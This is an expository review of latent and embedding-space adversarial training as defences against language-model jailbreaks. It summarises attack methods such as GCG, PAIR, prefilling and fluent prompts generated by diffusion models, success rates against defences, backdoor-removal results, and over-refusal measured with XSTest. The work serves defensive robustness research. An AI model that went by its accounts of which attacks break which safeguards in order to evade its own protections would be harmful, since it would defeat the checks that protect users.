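Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states in a deeper layer. Researchers had already tried it on image classifiers when Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They split the network at a chosen layer into f, which turns the text x into hidden states, and g, which turns those states into an output. Training minimises

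average over the data of [ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]  over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the desired output. Each training step has three stages:

1. The model processes the text up to the chosen layer.
2. PGD looks for a change δ to the hidden states, within the budget, that raises the loss on y.
3. With δ in place, an ordinary update changes the weights to make y more likely.

Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trial and error, and in Llama-2-7B-chat they perturbed layer 4 of 32. They used the perturbations to stand in for inputs that the developers have not thought of, and did not expect a real attacker to edit hidden states. However, some of the perturbed states may not correspond to any possible text.

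LAT's benefit was much clearer for images than for text. Casper and colleagues measured how much each method improved the trade-off between clean performance and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. On ImageNet, LAT improved it 68% more than adversarial training on the input did. In text classification, LAT improved it only 1.1% more than training on perturbed embeddings did. They did not test jailbreaks, and they acknowledged that "it is difficult to interpret the meaning of the perturbation size".

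Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against worst-case changes to its hidden states, without an explicit penalty on derivatives. When the allowed changes are small, the effect is nearly the same as that of such a penalty, as with adversarial training on inputs, so LAT acts as a penalty on the output's sensitivity to hidden units. When larger changes are allowed, LAT also trains on the loss farther from the original hidden states. Like other penalties on this sensitivity, however, it does not limit how far a change in the prompt can move the hidden states.

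Here too, training could reduce the effect of the perturbation by rescaling the hidden states, without making the model more robust. Most current language models normalise the residual stream at the input to each layer, so doubling the embeddings and everything the layers add to the stream leaves the output practically unchanged but halves the relative size of a fixed perturbation. Fine-tuning is probably too short for this to happen much, though nobody seems to have checked.

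### Aiming at a particular failure

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. If P is the probability the model gives to an answer while its hidden states are perturbed, the attack minimises

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

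and the model's training minimises the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Suppose a perturbation raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.001 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of the refusal from 0.99 to 0.3. The attack loss falls from 11.5 to 1.05, and the defence loss rises from 0.01 to 1.90. The next weight update makes the refusal more likely under that perturbation.

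A model could keep the defence loss low by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added a loss on harmless conversations, computed without perturbations. For Llama-2, this loss rewarded helpful answers, and for Llama-3 it penalised any change from the original model's predictions.

They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own Euclidean budget, and only at prompt positions. Untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT against GCG and against prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

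Xhonneux and colleagues also used perturbations meant to elicit specific harmful answers, but applied them only to the embeddings. Their main method, CAT, moves each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding size, in ten steps. Changes to the embeddings pass through the whole network, so training covers every layer's sensitivity. LAT doesn't cover the layers before its perturbation, but it can perturb more abstract representations directly.

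Some evidence suggests that robustness to embedding changes carries over to text. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the same way without perturbations, it became no more robust. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on a simplified transformer's error under prompt attacks. This bound falls as the embedding budget grows.

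### What the designers reported

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding perturbations and compared this with refusal training, which uses the same kind of examples without perturbations. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewords the request. AutoPrompt searches for tokens automatically, and the many-shot attack puts many examples before the request.

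| Attack | Undefended (%) | Refusal training (%) | With LAT and embedding perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The reported side effects were small. The model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, down from 100%, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,000 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues reported no Llama-3 model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so these figures do not show how much the deeper layers contributed.

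The success rates also depend heavily on the grader, the model that classifies answers as harmful or not. With a second grader, PAIR's success rate on the undefended model was 54.0%, six times the figure in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues thought that even the stricter grader sometimes overcounted harmful answers.

LAT also gave encouraging results against backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that switch on harmful behaviour. When the researchers did not know the triggers, ordinary fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoors from five models. Adding LAT made all five much less harmful when the trigger appeared. LAT was meant for cases like this, since a trigger can be any phrase and need not resemble a small change to another prompt.

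In the best result Xhonneux and colleagues reported, a model trained with a variant of CAT resisted GCG, PAIR and a third attack on every request. But they tested only 40 requests, so the attacks' true success rate could still be 7%.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). The researchers used adaptive attacks, tuning gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning or automated search to each defence. They also recruited more than 500 people for a red-teaming competition. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

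Of the twelve defences, three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model, four use a separate filter, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. The twelve include neither LAT nor embedding-space adversarial training. Circuit Breakers is the only one that trains directly on hidden states. It redirects the states that lead to harmful text, but does not train against worst-case perturbations of them. A reinforcement-learning attack against it succeeded on 100% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

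This is only indirect evidence about LAT. Nasr and colleagues attributed the failure of the three training defences to their use of fixed or weak attacks. They noted that in image classification, only methods that optimise the perturbations during training have given meaningful robustness. LAT does this, but it perturbs the hidden states rather than the text an attacker controls.

### Direct tests of LAT

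Two later comparisons included LAT and CAT. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced a method that perturbs the embeddings of reworded harmful prompts, tested 40 HarmBench requests, both directly and with six kinds of attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 requests, both directly and with four kinds of attack. Both papers counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. They measured refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse. All results are for Llama-3-8B.

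| Training | Broken, *MixAT* (%) | XSTest answered, same test (%) | Broken, Hu and colleagues (%) | XSTest answered, same test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 40.0 (released), 67.5 (retrained) | 63.6 (released), 84.4 (retrained) | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 15.0 | 47.6 | 77 | 45.6 |

LAT increased refusals far more than Sheshadri and colleagues had reported. Their released model answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests, while the undefended model answered 98.0%. MixAT reports that the published code did not reproduce the released model's robustness. The LAT model trained for that paper refused less often than the released one but was easier to break.

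LAT's much worse result in the second comparison comes almost entirely from one attack. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), a separate language model generates fluent prompts without access to the target model. This attack broke the LAT model on 98% of requests, while none of five other attacks broke it on more than 20%. It also broke Circuit Breakers on 100% and MixAT on 88%.

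The attack generates 2,000 prompts per request and succeeds if even one answer is graded harmful. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful would produce a success rate of 86% even if no answer were harmful. But grading errors probably do not explain the result. The attack was also the strongest with a different grader and on a different set of requests. Best-of-N, which tries many random changes to the characters in a prompt and is scored by the same rule, broke the LAT model on only 6% of requests.

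An attack without access to the model did better than attacks that used its gradients, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs for gradient masking. This sign is less informative for text, because gradient attacks on text are often weak even when there is no defence to mask the gradients. On the undefended Llama-3 model, a version of PGD succeeded on 13% of requests and GCG on 70%, while Best-of-N succeeded on all of them.

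Nobody seems to have published an attack designed to defeat LAT. The 98% came from prompts not tailored to the defence, so an adaptive attacker should do at least as well. Human attackers may also find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that, against four defences, people conversing with a model over several turns succeeded much more often than six automated attacks.

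Hu and colleagues also tested what embedding perturbations contribute by training one model on fluent prompts from a diffusion language model and another on the same kind of prompts with perturbed embeddings.

| Training | Best-of-N success (%) | Fluent-prompt success (%) | Any attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Fluent prompts only | 88 | 23 | 88 |
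| Both | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Perturbing the embeddings protected against random character changes but hardly against natural rewordings. Training on varied prompts had the opposite effect. LAT resembled CAT, with attack success rates of 0% under Best-of-N and 94% under fluent prompts, so moving the perturbations to deeper layers did not solve the problem. The 36% for the combined method may be optimistic, because its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack. Two of the researchers, Günnemann and Schwinn, had also helped develop CAT, which makes CAT's poor result here more credible.

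### What carries over from image classifiers

Generating new attacks throughout training helps language models, as it does image models. When all of MixAT's adversarial examples were generated in advance, the share of requests for which an attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. Language models also show a trade-off between robustness and ordinary usefulness, but they lose usefulness by refusing harmless requests, rather than through the lower clean accuracy seen in image models.

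An image classifier should keep the same label when the image changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, as Hu and colleagues point out. An attacker on a language model therefore does not have to stay close to any original text, so a small perturbation budget in the hidden states is a training setting and does not describe what the attacker may do.

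Researchers have not agreed on that setting. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) re-implements latent adversarial training (LAT) with different layers and a fixed limit on the Euclidean norm of the perturbation.

| Work | What training perturbs | Limit on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embeddings | 5% to 10% of average embedding size, per token |
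| Sheshadri and colleagues | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24, 30 | Separate Euclidean limit for each layer, tuned |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 | Euclidean length of 6.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Embeddings | None, apart from the number of attack steps |

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) perturbs only the dimensions that seem most important for refusals. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) advises against intervening in very late layers. For suffix attacks, the number of tokens is a more natural budget. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes quadratically longer. However, a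 token budget does not cover rewording.

Language models also have no standard test comparable to AutoAttack. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against their CAT version of Zephyr-7B and on 40% against the R2D2 version. MixAT tested the released models and reported the reverse ranking, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. The two XSTest figures for the same undefended Llama-3 model, 98.0% and 66.0%, differ by more than many of the effects under study.

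A fixed set of automated attacks would make results easier to compare, but could still miss many attacks that work. When Nasr and colleagues tested their automated search and human attackers on the same tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task.
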